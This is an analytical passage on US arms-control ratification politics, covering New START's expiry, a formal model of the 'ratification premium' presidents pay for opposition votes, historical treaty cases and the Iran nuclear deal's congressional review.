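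*Putin's New START Offer* (Dodge and Payne, 2025) makes the conservative case against Biden's decision to extend the treaty without conditions. Dodge and Payne, a former Pentagon official, argue that China's nuclear build-up was already apparent and that Russia could not be trusted to comply. They also criticize Obama for "ramming a rather bad treaty through a 'lame duck' session of Congress". Thirteen Republicans had voted for the treaty, but the party still disagreed about it.

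In February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START. Russia said it would respect the numerical limits but stopped exchanging data and allowing inspections. The Biden administration suspended its own participation in verification that June but kept to the limits. The State Department later reported that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024.

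In September 2025, Putin offered to observe the treaty's limits for a year after it expired. Trump, by then in his second term, called this a good idea but never formally replied, according to Liang (2026) in *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*. On the day the treaty expired, Trump said he wanted a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" instead. Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that real arms control had to include China, PBS reported in *Russia says it regrets expiration of last nuclear arms treaty*. China refused to join disarmament talks at that stage.

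Democrats in both houses introduced resolutions urging Trump to negotiate a successor and not to enlarge the deployed arsenal. Democratic senator Jeff Merkley led a group of legislators who warned Trump and Rubio about the loss of binding limits, according to *After New START* (2026). Two senior House Republicans, Brian Mast and Keith Self, offered instead to support the administration's efforts to "modernize arms-control approaches". Devyatkin calls support in Congress notably bipartisan, but his only Republican example is a representative who favoured dialogue with Russia.

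Republican voters seem to have been more willing to keep the limits. In a January 2026 poll published by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a group that works to reduce nuclear dangers, 85% of Trump's voters wanted him to accept Putin's offer.

No American president withdrew from New START. The treaty expired because Biden had already used the one extension it allowed, and Trump did not take up a proposed informal substitute.

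### What has replaced the limits

Six days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister told parliament that Russia would stay within the old limits as long as the United States did. The United States has made no matching public pledge. Negotiators in Abu Dhabi reportedly discussed an informal six-month understanding. The Kremlin confirmed this, but American officials did not. In late September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

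On 19 November 2026 Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement contained no steps towards limiting arsenals, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026). But Xi left out China's usual demand that the other two make deep cuts first, which may be a small opening for arms control talks.

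Charles Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, called the summit "a historic embarrassment", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Republicans had just lost control of Congress in the midterm elections. If Trump negotiates a treaty in the next two years, he will need many Democratic votes to approve it.

### The modernisation programme today

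Modernisation has continued after the treaty ended and has grown well beyond Obama's plan. The Congressional Budget Office (2025) estimates that nuclear forces will cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034. Of that, $460 billion is for modernisation and $129 billion is an allowance for programmes costing more than planned. The total excludes the latest cost increases for Sentinel, the new land-based missile. The office's earlier estimate, for 2015 to 2024, was $348 billion. Neither estimate is adjusted for inflation.

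The Energy Department's share is the closest comparison with the 2010 bargain, although it covers slightly more than weapons activities. It was $21 billion in the 2025 request, while Obama's plan had reached about $9.4 billion by 2020. GAO's *National Nuclear Security Administration*, an October 2026 report by Congress's auditors, puts the cost of the current effort to modernise warheads and their facilities at $200 billion over two decades. The NNSA has lost 12% of its federal staff since early in fiscal year 2025.

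The bargain of 2010 explains only part of this growth. Russia and China have given both parties new reasons to spend, and Congress has itself ordered a new nuclear-armed cruise missile for the navy. Much of the increase also comes from cost overruns on existing projects. In October 2026 the agency set a budget of $23.5 billion for the main building of a plutonium plant at Savannah River in South Carolina, according to ExchangeMonitor's *NNSA sets $23.5 billion baseline for SRPPF main building* (2026). That is nearly twice the highest combined estimate in 2010 for the two buildings Kyl had wanted.

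## Why some presidents pay more than others for opposition votes

Barack Obama promised more than $85 billion for nuclear modernisation while he was trying to get New START approved. Less than eight years earlier, the Senate had approved a similar treaty from George W. Bush by 95 votes to 0, and Bush had given up almost nothing. Kreps and colleagues explain the difference by how far senators trust a president on the subject. When a hawk signs an arms treaty, senators can assume he thinks it is safe, because he would not otherwise want to cut weapons. A dove might want the cuts even if the other side was going to cheat. He can still get his treaty approved, but he has to pay a "ratification premium" in the form of larger side payments.

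The argument revises the old saying that only Richard Nixon, a lifelong anti-communist, could have gone to China. Under this argument, Hubert Humphrey, the Democrat whom Nixon beat in 1968, could also have gone, but he would have had to concede more to win opposition support.

### The players and an example

The model has three domestic players. The president negotiates the treaty, and the pivotal legislator casts the deciding vote. The endorser is a specialist in the legislature, typically more hawkish than her colleagues. The president and the endorser know whether the adversary will keep its side of the treaty, while the pivotal legislator has only a rough idea of the odds. They act in this order:

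1. Chance decides whether the adversary will comply or cheat, and the president and the endorser find out which.
2. The president proposes a level of cuts and may add a side payment to the endorser.
3. The adversary accepts if the cuts are deep enough.
4. The endorser supports the treaty or declines to.
5. The pivotal legislator, who has seen the payment and the endorser's decision, votes.

If the treaty fails, both countries keep their forces and the president suffers a political cost.

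Each player values the outcome at (1 − m) + g·m/(m + f), where m is the share of resources that the player's own country spends on its military and f is the adversary's share. The first term, 1 − m, is what remains for everything else. The fraction m/(m + f) is the country's share of whatever the two states are competing over, which depends on how its military effort compares with the adversary's. The weight g is how much the player cares about that competition, so hawks have a high g and doves a low one.

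Suppose both countries spend 0.2 and agree to cut to 0.1. Before the treaty, the formula gives 0.8 + g/2. If both sides cut, it gives 0.9 + g/2, so hawks and doves both gain 0.1 because the country saves money and the balance of power is unchanged. If the adversary cheats and stays at 0.2, the formula gives 0.9 + g/3, a change of 0.1 − g/6 from the pre-treaty value.

| | Adversary complies | Adversary cheats |
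|---|---|---|
| Dove (g = 0.5) | Gains 0.10 | Gains 0.02 |
| Hawk (g = 1) | Gains 0.10 | Loses 0.07 |

A president with g = 1 would sign this treaty only if he expected the adversary to comply. Senators can infer that from his signature, so they don't need an endorser. A president with g = 0.5 gains something whether or not the adversary complies, so his signature is no evidence that the treaty is safe. A senator with g = 1 and no other information would vote yes only if she thought the chance of compliance was at least 40%.

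The dove in this example is simplified. In the formal appendix, Kreps and colleagues require g to be more than four times f, so it would have to exceed 0.8 here. Under that condition, a president wants to cut unilaterally only if his country starts out spending more than its adversary.

Moderate hawks have the advantage. An extreme hawk signs no treaty, because even the smallest cuts the adversary would accept are more than he wants.

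### Why a purchased endorsement is still informative

Suppose the endorser is a hawk with g = 1 who also gets a partisan benefit of 0.15 from defeating the president's treaty. If the adversary will comply, the treaty is worth 0.1 to her, so she needs a side payment of at least 0.05 to support it. If the adversary will cheat, she loses 0.07 from the treaty as well as the partisan benefit, so she needs a side payment of about 0.22.

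A payment of 0.1 would therefore win her support only if the adversary was going to comply. Colleagues who see her accept it can conclude that the treaty is safe, even though they know she was paid. If she took 0.3, they could conclude nothing, since she would have accepted that much for a bad treaty too. This works only if the other senators can see the whole payment, because if part of it were secret, they couldn't tell whether she had taken 0.1 or 0.3.

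The dove in the example would pay the lower price. He gains 0.1 from a treaty that the adversary honours, and he keeps 0.05 of that after the payment if each unit costs him as much as it is worth to her. A treaty that the adversary will break is worth only 0.02 to him, so he would not pay 0.22 to get it approved.

The endorser in this example wants compensation only because of partisanship, since even a hawk benefits from equal cuts when both sides make them. If a lopsided treaty required her country to go down to 0.05 and the adversary only to 0.1, she would lose about 0.02 even with full compliance, and would want compensation for that as well.

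Without side payments, a dovish president who faces a hawkish endorser can either propose the modest cuts she will support or propose deeper ones and risk defeat. With side payments, he can guarantee approval of deeper cuts. His best offer is the level of cuts that someone halfway between him and the endorser in hawkishness would choose. The more dovish he is, the deeper the cuts he proposes and the more he pays.

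The president can also pay the endorser less than the pivotal legislator, because the endorser already knows whether the treaty is good. The pivotal legislator cannot tell, so the president would have to offer her more than a president with a bad treaty would be willing to pay.

The formal model does not specify what a president offers opposition senators for their votes. Kreps and colleagues expect the offer to be military spending that the treaty does not restrict, because a senator who accepted an unrelated favour could hardly vouch for the treaty on security grounds. A dovish president's treaty may therefore reduce total military effort by much less than its limits would on their own.

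### The paired agreements

Kreps and colleagues compare two pairs of agreements. Each pair involves one Republican and one Democratic president. The first pair came out of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union. SALT I consisted of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and an Interim Agreement that restricted new long-range missiles for five years. Nixon submitted the Interim Agreement to both houses of Congress for approval by ordinary legislation.

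| Agreement | President | Signed | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SALT I: Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty | Nixon (Republican) | May 1972 | Senate 88–2, 3 August 1972 |
| SALT I: Interim Agreement | Nixon (Republican) | May 1972 | House 330–7, Senate 88–2, 1972 |
| SALT II | Carter (Democrat) | June 1979 | No vote |
| Moscow Treaty | George W. Bush (Republican) | 24 May 2002 | Senate 95–0, 6 March 2003 |
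| New START | Obama (Democrat) | 8 April 2010 | Senate 71–26, 22 December 2010 |

Some of these figures differ from the article's, which are inconsistent for the two later treaties. The article dates the Moscow Treaty to both 2001 and 2002 and gives the vote as both 94–0 and 95–0. The date and vote above come from the U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 108th Congress* (2003). For New START, the article gives both 71–24 and 71–26, and the Congressional Record confirms 71–26. The article's table also puts Democratic support for New START at 90%, but ProPublica's *Senate Vote 298* shows that no Democrat voted against it. For the Interim Agreement, Voteview's *92nd Congress > House > Vote 566* (1972) records one more vote in favour than the article does. None of these errors affects the argument.

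### Nixon and SALT I

Democrats held 55 of the 100 Senate seats in 1972, but by January Nixon's officials expected at most about twenty votes against an agreement. Nixon worried most about hawks in both parties. Before he left for the Moscow summit, he told Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, that talking to them was the "priority assignment". Kissinger's deputy thought the Republican right would complain but had "nowhere else to go".

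The most important hawk was a Democrat, Henry Jackson of Washington. He objected that the Interim Agreement allowed the Soviet Union more missiles, and he wanted Congress to insist on equal numbers in any later treaty. According to an article reprinted in the Congressional Record (1972), the administration gave no hint of accepting this reasoning until the Foreign Relations Committee had approved the agreements without reservations. Jackson also dropped a harsher proposal that threatened to end the agreement over Soviet conduct. The White House then backed his amendment, which the Senate adopted by 56 votes to 35, according to Voteview's *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 824* (1972). Nixon conceded little, because the demand for equality applied only to the next treaty.

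Nixon also promised money for the new Trident submarine and the B-1 bomber after the defence secretary and the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officers, made a last-minute demand for weapons modernisation. Kissinger later said these were steps the administration was "determined to do anyway". Nixon had already requested extra money for Trident before the agreements were final.

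Nixon also made concessions to win support for SALT I. In the American Archive of Public Broadcasting's *The United States and SALT* (1979), one of the agreement's supporters said he had backed it because Nixon firmly committed to a long list of new weapons, including the Trident, the B-1, the MX missile and the cruise missile. This was easier for Nixon because he wanted most of these weapons himself. The ratification premium is how much the president gives up by making a concession, which can be little even when legislators receive a great deal.

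The same speaker complained that the government had since cancelled, delayed or stretched out every promised programme. Carter himself had cancelled the B-1, and he was asking for support for a second agreement when some supporters of the first thought the government had not kept its promises to them.

### Carter and SALT II

Carter came into office saying he wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons, and he set aside the previous administration's nearly finished agreement to seek deeper cuts. Two days after the 1978 midterm elections, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, calculated that he would need to win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

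"It hurts your head," said Lawton Chiles, a Florida Democrat, who explained that most senators had no time to master the subject and looked for a colleague they could trust. Time's *Starting the campaign for a new U.S.-Soviet arms pact* reported that several undecided senators might follow John Glenn, an Ohio Democrat worried about verification, and that Jackson's influence would be even stronger.

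The White House failed to win over Jackson, who compared the treaty to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. It also hoped for support from Howard Baker, the Senate Republican leader, who had helped Carter with the Panama Canal treaties but was now planning to run for president. In May 1979 two White House aides predicted that Baker would look for a way to support SALT II while making the administration pay "a huge and well-publicized price". He came out against the treaty on 27 June, nine days after Carter signed it.

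That left Sam Nunn, a Democrat with a strong reputation on military matters. In July he offered to support the treaty in return for a much larger defence budget. On 2 August he and two colleagues asked for the budget to grow by at least 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation. Carter had requested 3 percent. He resisted in public, partly because a larger budget could cost him votes on the left. Three senators who favoured arms control had already warned him not to build up weapons that the treaty did not cover.

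Carter made some concessions in October and more on 12 December. Kreps and colleagues describe the final offer as an increase of around 4 percent, but the speech contains several figures. Carter (1979), in *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council*, promised to raise funding authority, the amount the Pentagon may commit, by more than 5 percent in the next budget and by an average of more than 4½ percent over five years. Actual spending in the next year would grow by just over 3 percent, much as before. Carter had met Nunn's demand as measured by funding authority, but his offer on actual spending had hardly changed.

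It is unclear how much of this was a concession to win support for the treaty. Time's *Nation* reported that Carter mainly wanted to keep up with the Soviet Union and was also thinking about the hostage crisis in Iran. But Carter later acknowledged that Nunn had used SALT II to extract promises of higher defence spending, and said he did not particularly object to the tactic.

Nunn wanted more. He was one of 19 senators, 11 Republicans and eight Democrats, who had praised Carter's defence plans but raised concerns about the treaty and the military balance. Carter replied on 17 December (*Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate*, 1979), proposing early meetings and saying he was confident of finding common ground. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan later that month, he withdrew the treaty from Senate consideration, according to the State Department's Office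 of the Historian.

Kreps and colleagues conclude that Carter came close to buying approval, but that a series of crises then made the Soviet Union look so untrustworthy that the price became too high. They cite the political scientist Dan Caldwell, who thinks the Senate would have approved SALT II if it had voted in mid to late August. The Foreign Relations Committee approved it in November, by 9 votes to 6, but Nunn's signature on the December letter suggests that even he was not fully committed. This explanation would fit either result, because approval could have been taken as evidence that Carter had paid enough. Testing the theory properly would require an estimate of the price made before anyone knew the outcome.

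### Bush, Obama and the Moscow Treaty

The Moscow Treaty limited each side to between 1,700 and 2,200 deployed long-range warheads by 2012. It had no inspections of its own and relied on those of START I. The Democrat John Kerry called it "as flimsy a treaty as the United States Senate has ever considered", and Kucia's *Senate Endorses Nuclear Reductions Treaty; Duma Delays* reported strong criticism from several Democrats in the debate. Still, no senator voted against the treaty. Democrats who wanted arms control preferred a weak treaty to none, and few Republicans suspected Bush of trusting Russia too much.

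The Democratic critics got very little for their votes. According to the Acronym Institute's *US Senate Approves Moscow Treaty, March 6*, the Senate voted 50 to 44 to reject an amendment that would have required its approval for any American withdrawal. Withdrawal was a real concern because Bush had left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty the year before. The amendment's supporters then voted for the treaty without that protection. The next day, in *Statement on Senate Ratification of the Moscow Treaty on Strategic Offensive Reductions*, Bush (2003) thanked the Republican Richard Lugar and the Democrat Joe Biden for negotiating the unanimous vote.

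New START made cuts similar to the Moscow Treaty's. By some counts the Moscow Treaty's were deeper, because New START counted each bomber as one warhead no matter how many it carried. But senators examined Obama's treaty far more closely. Michael McFaul, who worked on Obama's National Security Council, said that Bush could have asked legislators to trust him, but that they did not believe Obama had made "the best, smartest deal he could". Jeff Sessions, an Alabama Republican, argued that a president who wanted a world without nuclear weapons would not negotiate effectively. These remarks are good evidence for the theory because both concern confidence in the president.

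The two treaties also differed in other ways. Russia's 2008 invasion of Georgia gave senators a new reason to distrust Russia, whoever was president. New START also contained a new inspection system that senators had to assess.

A simpler explanation also accounts for much of the pattern. Democrats generally like arms control, so a Republican president who signs a treaty starts with most of the opposition in favour and needs only to keep enough of his own party. A Democratic president would have to persuade Republicans, who like arms control less, even if they trusted his judgement completely. The model includes both effects, but two pairs of cases are too few to separate them.

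The order of the cases is another problem. In each pair the Republican's agreement came first, so the Democrat faced whatever disappointment had built up since. Kreps and colleagues respond that SALT II was not bound to fail after SALT I, because it was nearly complete under President Ford. That weakens the objection but does not remove it, since nobody knows how a Republican president's version would have fared in the Senate of 1979. They also measure hawkishness by senators' general left–right voting records, which place Nunn slightly to the left of the pivotal senator, although he was more hawkish than that on defence.

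Since 1945, Republican presidents have signed more major arms treaties with Moscow than Democratic presidents and won larger majorities for them, but the two parties' ratification rates do not differ significantly. The clearest Democratic failure is the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected by 48 votes to 51 in 1999, with only 7% of Republicans in favour. A study of the bargaining over that treaty would help test the theory, which implies that either President Clinton refused to make the concessions needed to win a Republican endorser or no concessions would have won one.

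### Later tests

Kreps and colleagues left voters out of their model because few voters follow arms control closely. In a Pew survey just before the New START vote, 83% of Americans had heard little or nothing about the treaty. Most later research has nevertheless studied the public.

Mattes and Weeks (2019), in *Hawks, Doves, and Peace*, ran survey experiments and found that hawks are better placed at home than doves to begin a reconciliation with an enemy, which supports the model's starting point. However, Ghosn and Bayram (2025), in *The Cost of Dehumanization*, found that Americans became more likely to oppose cooperating with an adversary after politicians had described it in dehumanising terms, and that the effect was more durable when the politicians were Republicans. A hawk known for such language may therefore have damaged support for the agreement he later wants. Han, who surveyed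 2,324 American adults in 2025, argues that people judge an adversary's reliability by whether its cooperation is increasing or declining over time. This would help explain why SALT II lost support as Soviet conduct seemed to worsen.

None of these experiments involves legislators who bargain over side payments, so they leave the central claim about the premium untested.

The model also assumes that the foreign government makes a fixed concession and accepts any treaty that gives it enough. A real government can react to the president's reputation. Mattes and Weeks (2022), in *Reacting to the Olive Branch*, argue that hawks who make conciliatory gestures may be at a disadvantage abroad that could offset their advantage at home. A dove might get better terms by telling the foreign government that a hostile Senate will only approve a treaty with a larger concession. The endorser would then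 get what she wanted from the foreign government, and the president would have to give her less.

The foreign government could also object to the side payment. If a state agrees to cut its missiles and then sees its rival fund new ones, it may decide that its own cuts are unsafe. The Soviet Union and Russia do not seem to have objected to the spending that Carter and Obama offered, perhaps because they expected it. Twelve days after the Senate voted on the Moscow Treaty, however, Russia's lower house postponed considering it, citing the American decision to go to war in Iraq.

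Another assumption is that the treaty and the side payment either both take effect or both fail. New START's endorsers had no such guarantee, because the promised funding depended on annual budgets, which later fell short. In the example, an endorser who expected to receive only half of what the president promised would ask for 0.10 instead of 0.05.

### Demands raised after signature

A president can try to settle an endorser's demands during the negotiations. Carter's administration let Edward Rowny, a general close to Jackson, represent the Joint Chiefs on the SALT II delegation, but Rowny resigned just before the signing and Jackson opposed the treaty. Papers Past's *Carter has uphill fight ahead over S.A.L.T. II* reports that Baker warned Carter before the signing not to present the treaty on a "take-it-or-leave-it" basis, and that Baker and Jackson both predicted the Senate would amend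 it.

Early consultation cannot settle the price of an endorsement, because the endorser cannot commit to not asking for more later. Once the president has signed, he will look weak if the Senate rejects the treaty. In the example, he still gains by paying any price below 0.1, so an endorser who accepted 0.05 during the talks could return and ask for almost twice as much. Her support would still be informative at the higher price, because 0.1 is well below the 0.22 she would want for a bad treaty.

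In the actual cases, the endorsers all made demands after the agreement was signed. Jackson pressed his amendment after Nixon had signed SALT I, and Nunn stated his terms for supporting SALT II about a month after the signing. With New START, Republicans had stated their main demand in advance, but the amount they wanted kept growing. After the party's gains in the November 2010 elections, a Senate staff member told Arms Control Today that "the price for New START just went up".

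Senators can also make demands about the treaty itself. FAS's *SALT Hearings Provided Drama — But Little Action* (1979) describes how the Foreign Relations Committee sorted amendments by how far they involved the Soviet Union. Some, such as instructions about the next round of talks, did not have to be communicated to Moscow. Others required the president to notify the Soviet government but not to obtain a reply. Both kinds let a senator claim an achievement without reopening the negotiation.

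A long wait between signature and ratification makes all of this worse. Uppsala University (2026) points out that the longer the wait, the more likely a change of government is to alter the conditions that made signing possible. SALT II waited only six months, under the same president, and events still prevented its ratification. By consulting an endorser early, a president can learn roughly what she will want and avoid terms she could never accept. But he should expect to offer her more after signing, and should keep something in reserve.

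### What polarisation does to the price

Polarisation raises the premium for opposition votes in two ways. It widens the gap in hawkishness between a Democratic president and the pivotal senator, so more presidents count as doves whose judgement the Senate doubts. It also increases what opposition legislators gain from defeating a president. In the example, if the endorser's partisan benefit rises from 0.15 to 0.25, she requires 0.15 instead of 0.05 to endorse a good treaty. The treaty is worth only 0.1 to the president, so he refuses and it fails, even though both countries would have been better off with it.

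Her endorsement is no less informative, because the gap between her two prices, g/6, depends on her hawkishness and not on her partisanship. Colleagues could still learn from her decision, but her price is now too high for the president to meet.

*Electoral Politics, Party Polarization, and Arms Control* argues from historical evidence and voting data that polarisation and electoral politics explain the opposition to New START better than ideology does. It also argues that holding the vote after the midterm elections gave a few moderate Republicans enough political cover to support the treaty. If so, timing may sometimes be as effective as money in winning opposition votes. Alexander's complaint that the rushed session drove Republicans away is evidence against this.

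When opposition votes require larger concessions, Kreps and colleagues expect Democratic presidents to accept shallower cuts, make the larger concessions, or choose a form of agreement that doesn't need a Senate vote. The last option avoids the extra concessions, but it leaves the agreement without any opposition legislator who has endorsed it or received something in return for supporting it.

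## The Iran nuclear deal and the Paris Agreement: commitments made without the opposition

In 2015 Barack Obama completed two major agreements in forms that needed no Republican votes. Under the Iran nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Under the Paris Agreement, almost every country agreed to publish targets for its greenhouse gas emissions and report on its progress. Republicans held 54 Senate seats that year, so with all 100 senators voting, a treaty would have needed at least 21 Republican votes. Donald Trump later withdrew the United States from the Iran deal and, twice, from the Paris Agreement.

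### Why the Iran deal was not a treaty

The United States negotiated with Iran alongside Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China. An interim agreement in November 2013 restricted parts of Iran's nuclear programme while the governments negotiated a final one, giving Congress about 20 months to say what it wanted. In March 2014, 23 senators led by the Democrat Carl Levin wrote to Obama that they hoped a final agreement would require Iran to dismantle its weapons-related facilities, including those for enriching uranium, according to USIP's *Congress Warns Iran in Letters to Obama*. The governments concluded a deal in Vienna on 14 July 2015 that instead let Iran keep a smaller enrichment programme under inspection.

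Secretary of State John Kerry annoyed conservatives by explaining that the Iran deal was not a treaty because the Senate no longer passed them. The Daily Signal's *What John Kerry Gets Wrong About the Senate* (2015) replied that the Senate had consented to more than 160 treaties under George W. Bush, and said Obama had avoided a treaty out of expedience. But many of those 160 treaties were routine, and a nuclear agreement with Iran was always going to be harder to pass. In December 2012 the Senate had fallen five votes short of approving even a UN convention on disability rights, although Bob Dole, the former Republican leader, came to the chamber to support it.

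A political commitment was also convenient because the laws that imposed American sanctions already let the president waive many of them. Obama could deliver much of what Iran wanted without a new vote. But only Congress could repeal those sanctions, so the relief would last only as long as presidents kept renewing the waivers.

### The letter from 47 senators

Opposition senators made this point to Iran directly during the talks. On 9 March 2015, in *An Open Letter to the Leaders of the Islamic Republic of Iran*, Tom Cotton of Arkansas and 46 other Republican senators wrote that they would regard any deal Congress had not approved as merely an agreement between Obama and Ayatollah Khamenei, and that the next president could revoke it "with the stroke of a pen". They added that Obama would leave office in January 2017, while most of them would remain in office well beyond that, perhaps for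 decades. PBS reported that the signers included Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, and several likely presidential candidates.

The signers of the 1919 round robin had also warned a president before his text was final, but they told him what they wanted instead. Cotton's group addressed Iran's government and did not say what terms they would support.

Iran's foreign minister, Mohammad Javad Zarif, called the letter a "propaganda ploy". He said that a successor who revoked the deal would violate international law (Rome, 2015, *Senators sign "open letter" to Iranian leaders*). Kerry objected that the senators were wrong to treat the plan as legally binding and to think that Congress could modify its terms. Kerry's first objection undercut Zarif's claim about international law. It also strengthened the senators' main argument, because a president can drop a political commitment at least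 as easily as an executive agreement.

USIP's *GOP Letter on Iran* lists the seven Republican senators who did not sign Cotton's letter: Lamar Alexander, Dan Coats, Thad Cochran, Susan Collins, Bob Corker, Jeff Flake and Lisa Murkowski. Six of the 13 Republicans who had voted for New START were still in the Senate, and only one of them, Johnny Isakson, signed. The Republicans who had bargained with Obama in 2010 were therefore still reluctant to rule out an agreement in advance. Corker, who now chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, was working on a bill to give Congress a formal review.

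### How the Review Act reversed the burden

Corker and the committee's senior Democrat, Ben Cardin, negotiated a version that Obama would accept. They halved the normal review period to 30 days and dropped a requirement that the president certify that Iran was not supporting terrorism against Americans. Congress passed the *Iran Nuclear Agreement Review Act of 2015* in May, by 98 votes to 1 in the Senate, where Cotton cast the only vote against it, and 400 to 25 in the House.

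The Act applied to any nuclear agreement with Iran, whether or not it was legally binding. The president had to send Congress the text and every annex within five days, along with an assessment of how well the United States could verify Iran's compliance. He could not lift any more of the sanctions that Congress had imposed until the review ended. If he submitted the deal between 10 July and 7 September, the review would last 60 days. The Congressional Research Service's *Procedures for Congressional Action in Relation to a Nuclear Agreement with Iran* explains this as a way to keep the August recess from using up the review time. The negotiators finished five days too late to qualify for a shorter review.

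The Act provided for three outcomes:

- If Congress enacted a resolution approving the deal, the president could lift sanctions.
- If Congress enacted a resolution disapproving it, he could not.
- If Congress enacted neither, he could lift sanctions.

A treaty needs the approval of two-thirds of the Senate, so 34 senators can defeat one. Under the Review Act, the Iran deal would go ahead unless Congress enacted a resolution of disapproval. Obama could veto that resolution, and overriding him would take two-thirds of both houses, so 34 senators could save the deal by voting to sustain his veto.

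This changed whose votes were worth bargaining for. A treaty would have needed 67 votes in the Senate, and the 67th most favourable senator in 2015 was a Republican. To sustain a veto Obama needed only 34, so he could lose a dozen senators from his own side and still succeed. He therefore concentrated on Democrats. PBS described Kerry's Senate hearing that July as more a chance to reassure Democrats than an attempt to persuade Republicans. In August Obama sent the New York Democrat Jerrold Nadler a letter promising to strengthen military help for Israel and keep up other pressure on Iran. Nadler then endorsed the deal.

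Republicans accepted these terms because they might otherwise have had no vote. Ron Johnson of Wisconsin proposed an amendment that would have made any deal a treaty, but the Senate rejected it by 57 votes to 39. The amendment would probably have driven away the Democrats whose support made the bill safe from a veto. After the deal was concluded, some members of the House still argued that it was a treaty and that the Act did not apply to it, according to GovInfo. That argument is weak because the Act's definition expressly covers political commitments.

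### The votes of September 2015

Corker, who had refused to sign Cotton's letter, became one of the deal's critics. At the July hearing, he said Iran had "fleeced" Kerry, and Kerry replied that a better deal was "fantasy, pure and simple" (USIP's *Kerry, Moniz Testify on Iran Deal*). Ed Royce, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, objected that Iran would receive a "cash bonanza". Kerry told the House that if Congress rejected the deal, "we walk away alone", because the other powers would drop their own sanctions (The Forward's *John Kerry Says Rejecting Deal Gives Iran 'Fast Track' to Bomb*).

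Some Democrats were unhappy too. Fanack reported that Bob Menendez of New Jersey complained that the administration had not consulted Congress closely during the talks.

On 10 September the Senate voted 58 to 42 to end debate on a resolution of disapproval, two votes short of the 60 needed. All 54 Republicans, including the seven who had not signed the letter, voted to end debate, as did the Democrats Cardin, Menendez, Joe Manchin and Charles Schumer. Two further attempts failed the following week, so Obama never had to use his veto. The House voted down a resolution approving the deal by 269 to 162.

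The Iran deal took effect even though majorities in both houses of Congress had opposed it. No Republican had voted for it, and the next presidential election was 14 months away. Iran and the European governments therefore had clear warning that the next administration might oppose the deal.

### Withdrawal, and what remains in 2026

The Review Act also gave later Congresses a quick way to end the deal. Every 90 days the president had to certify, among other things, that Iran was complying and that suspending sanctions was vital to national security. If he did not, party leaders could introduce a bill to restore the sanctions, and the Senate could pass it by a simple majority after no more than ten hours of debate.

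Trump declined to certify the Iran deal in October 2017, when Republicans controlled both houses of Congress. They had 60 days to introduce a bill in response but did not do so. Some may have come to think that breaking the deal was worse than keeping it, while others may just have wanted Trump to make the decision. On 8 May 2018 he withdrew from the deal and began restoring sanctions, neither of which required a vote in Congress.

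Iran had by then shipped almost all its enriched uranium abroad, and international inspectors had repeatedly found that Iran was within the deal's limits. Iran lost much of the economic benefit it had received in return. Its oil exports fell from more than 2 million barrels a day to well under 1 million in 2019. The United States also threatened to penalize foreign companies that did business with Iran, and the French company Total gave up its share of a gas project worth nearly $5 billion. European governments wanted to keep the deal but could not protect their own companies from the penalties.

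They also lost the limits on Iran's programme. Iran kept to them for about a year after the American withdrawal, then began to exceed them in stages. It could do so fairly quickly because the deal had let it put its surplus centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, into monitored storage instead of destroying them. A state that doubts its partner's next government will honour an agreement has good reason to make only concessions it can reverse.

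From 2021, Joe Biden's administration tried to revive the deal. Iran asked for a guarantee that no later president would withdraw again, which Biden had no power to give, and the talks failed. In September 2025 Britain, France and Germany used "snapback", the deal's procedure for restoring UN sanctions. Russia and China rejected the move.

In 2026 the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. A memorandum signed on 14 June ended more than three months of fighting and opened 60 days of negotiations, but Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026) found it unclear how Iran could get economic relief while the Security Council was divided over snapback. In September the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors had monitored the nuclear deal, referred Iran to the council for the first time in 20 years, according to Kossaify's *UN sanctions committee paralyzed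 as nuclear watchdog refers Iran to Security Council* (2026).

In early November, Iran was reviewing proposals passed on by Qatar, and International Business Times' *Chances of U.S.-Iran Deal Reportedly Climb With Tehran Showing More Flexibility* (2026) described a new agreement as more likely than before. Iran still refused to send its enriched uranium abroad, according to RFE/RL's *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*. Later that month, the G7 countries promised to keep enforcing the restored sanctions (Sputnik's *G7 Countries Call on Iran to Resume Cooperation With IAEA* (2026)).

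The 2015 limits are therefore gone, and snapback is the main part of the deal that still matters. The Review Act also remains law. Its terms would cover a new nuclear agreement made by Trump, and from January 2027 his opponents will control Congress, which would review the agreement.

### Whether a concession could have won Republicans on Iran

Obama had no obvious equivalent to offer Republicans of the nuclear funding he had offered for New START. They objected to the Iran deal because it let Iran enrich uranium and gave it access to money. These were the main things Iran was getting, so Obama could not have met the objections without Iran's agreement. More weapons for Israel or new sanctions over Iran's missiles might have won over a few senators, but probably not 21.

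Nobody tested this. Once the Review Act had passed, Obama could protect the deal with Democratic votes alone, and a Republican endorsement would have helped him only after he left office.

### The Byrd–Hagel resolution

The Senate had given much earlier and more specific advice about climate agreements. On 25 July 1997, less than five months before governments met in Kyoto to finish a climate treaty, it voted 95 to 0 for a resolution by the Democrat Robert Byrd and the Republican Chuck Hagel. The text, in the Congressional Record's *Expressing Sense of Senate Regarding U.N. Framework Convention on Climate Change* (1997), advised against signing any agreement that would:

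- require developed countries to limit their emissions, unless it also set specific commitments for developing countries in the same period; or
- seriously harm the US economy.

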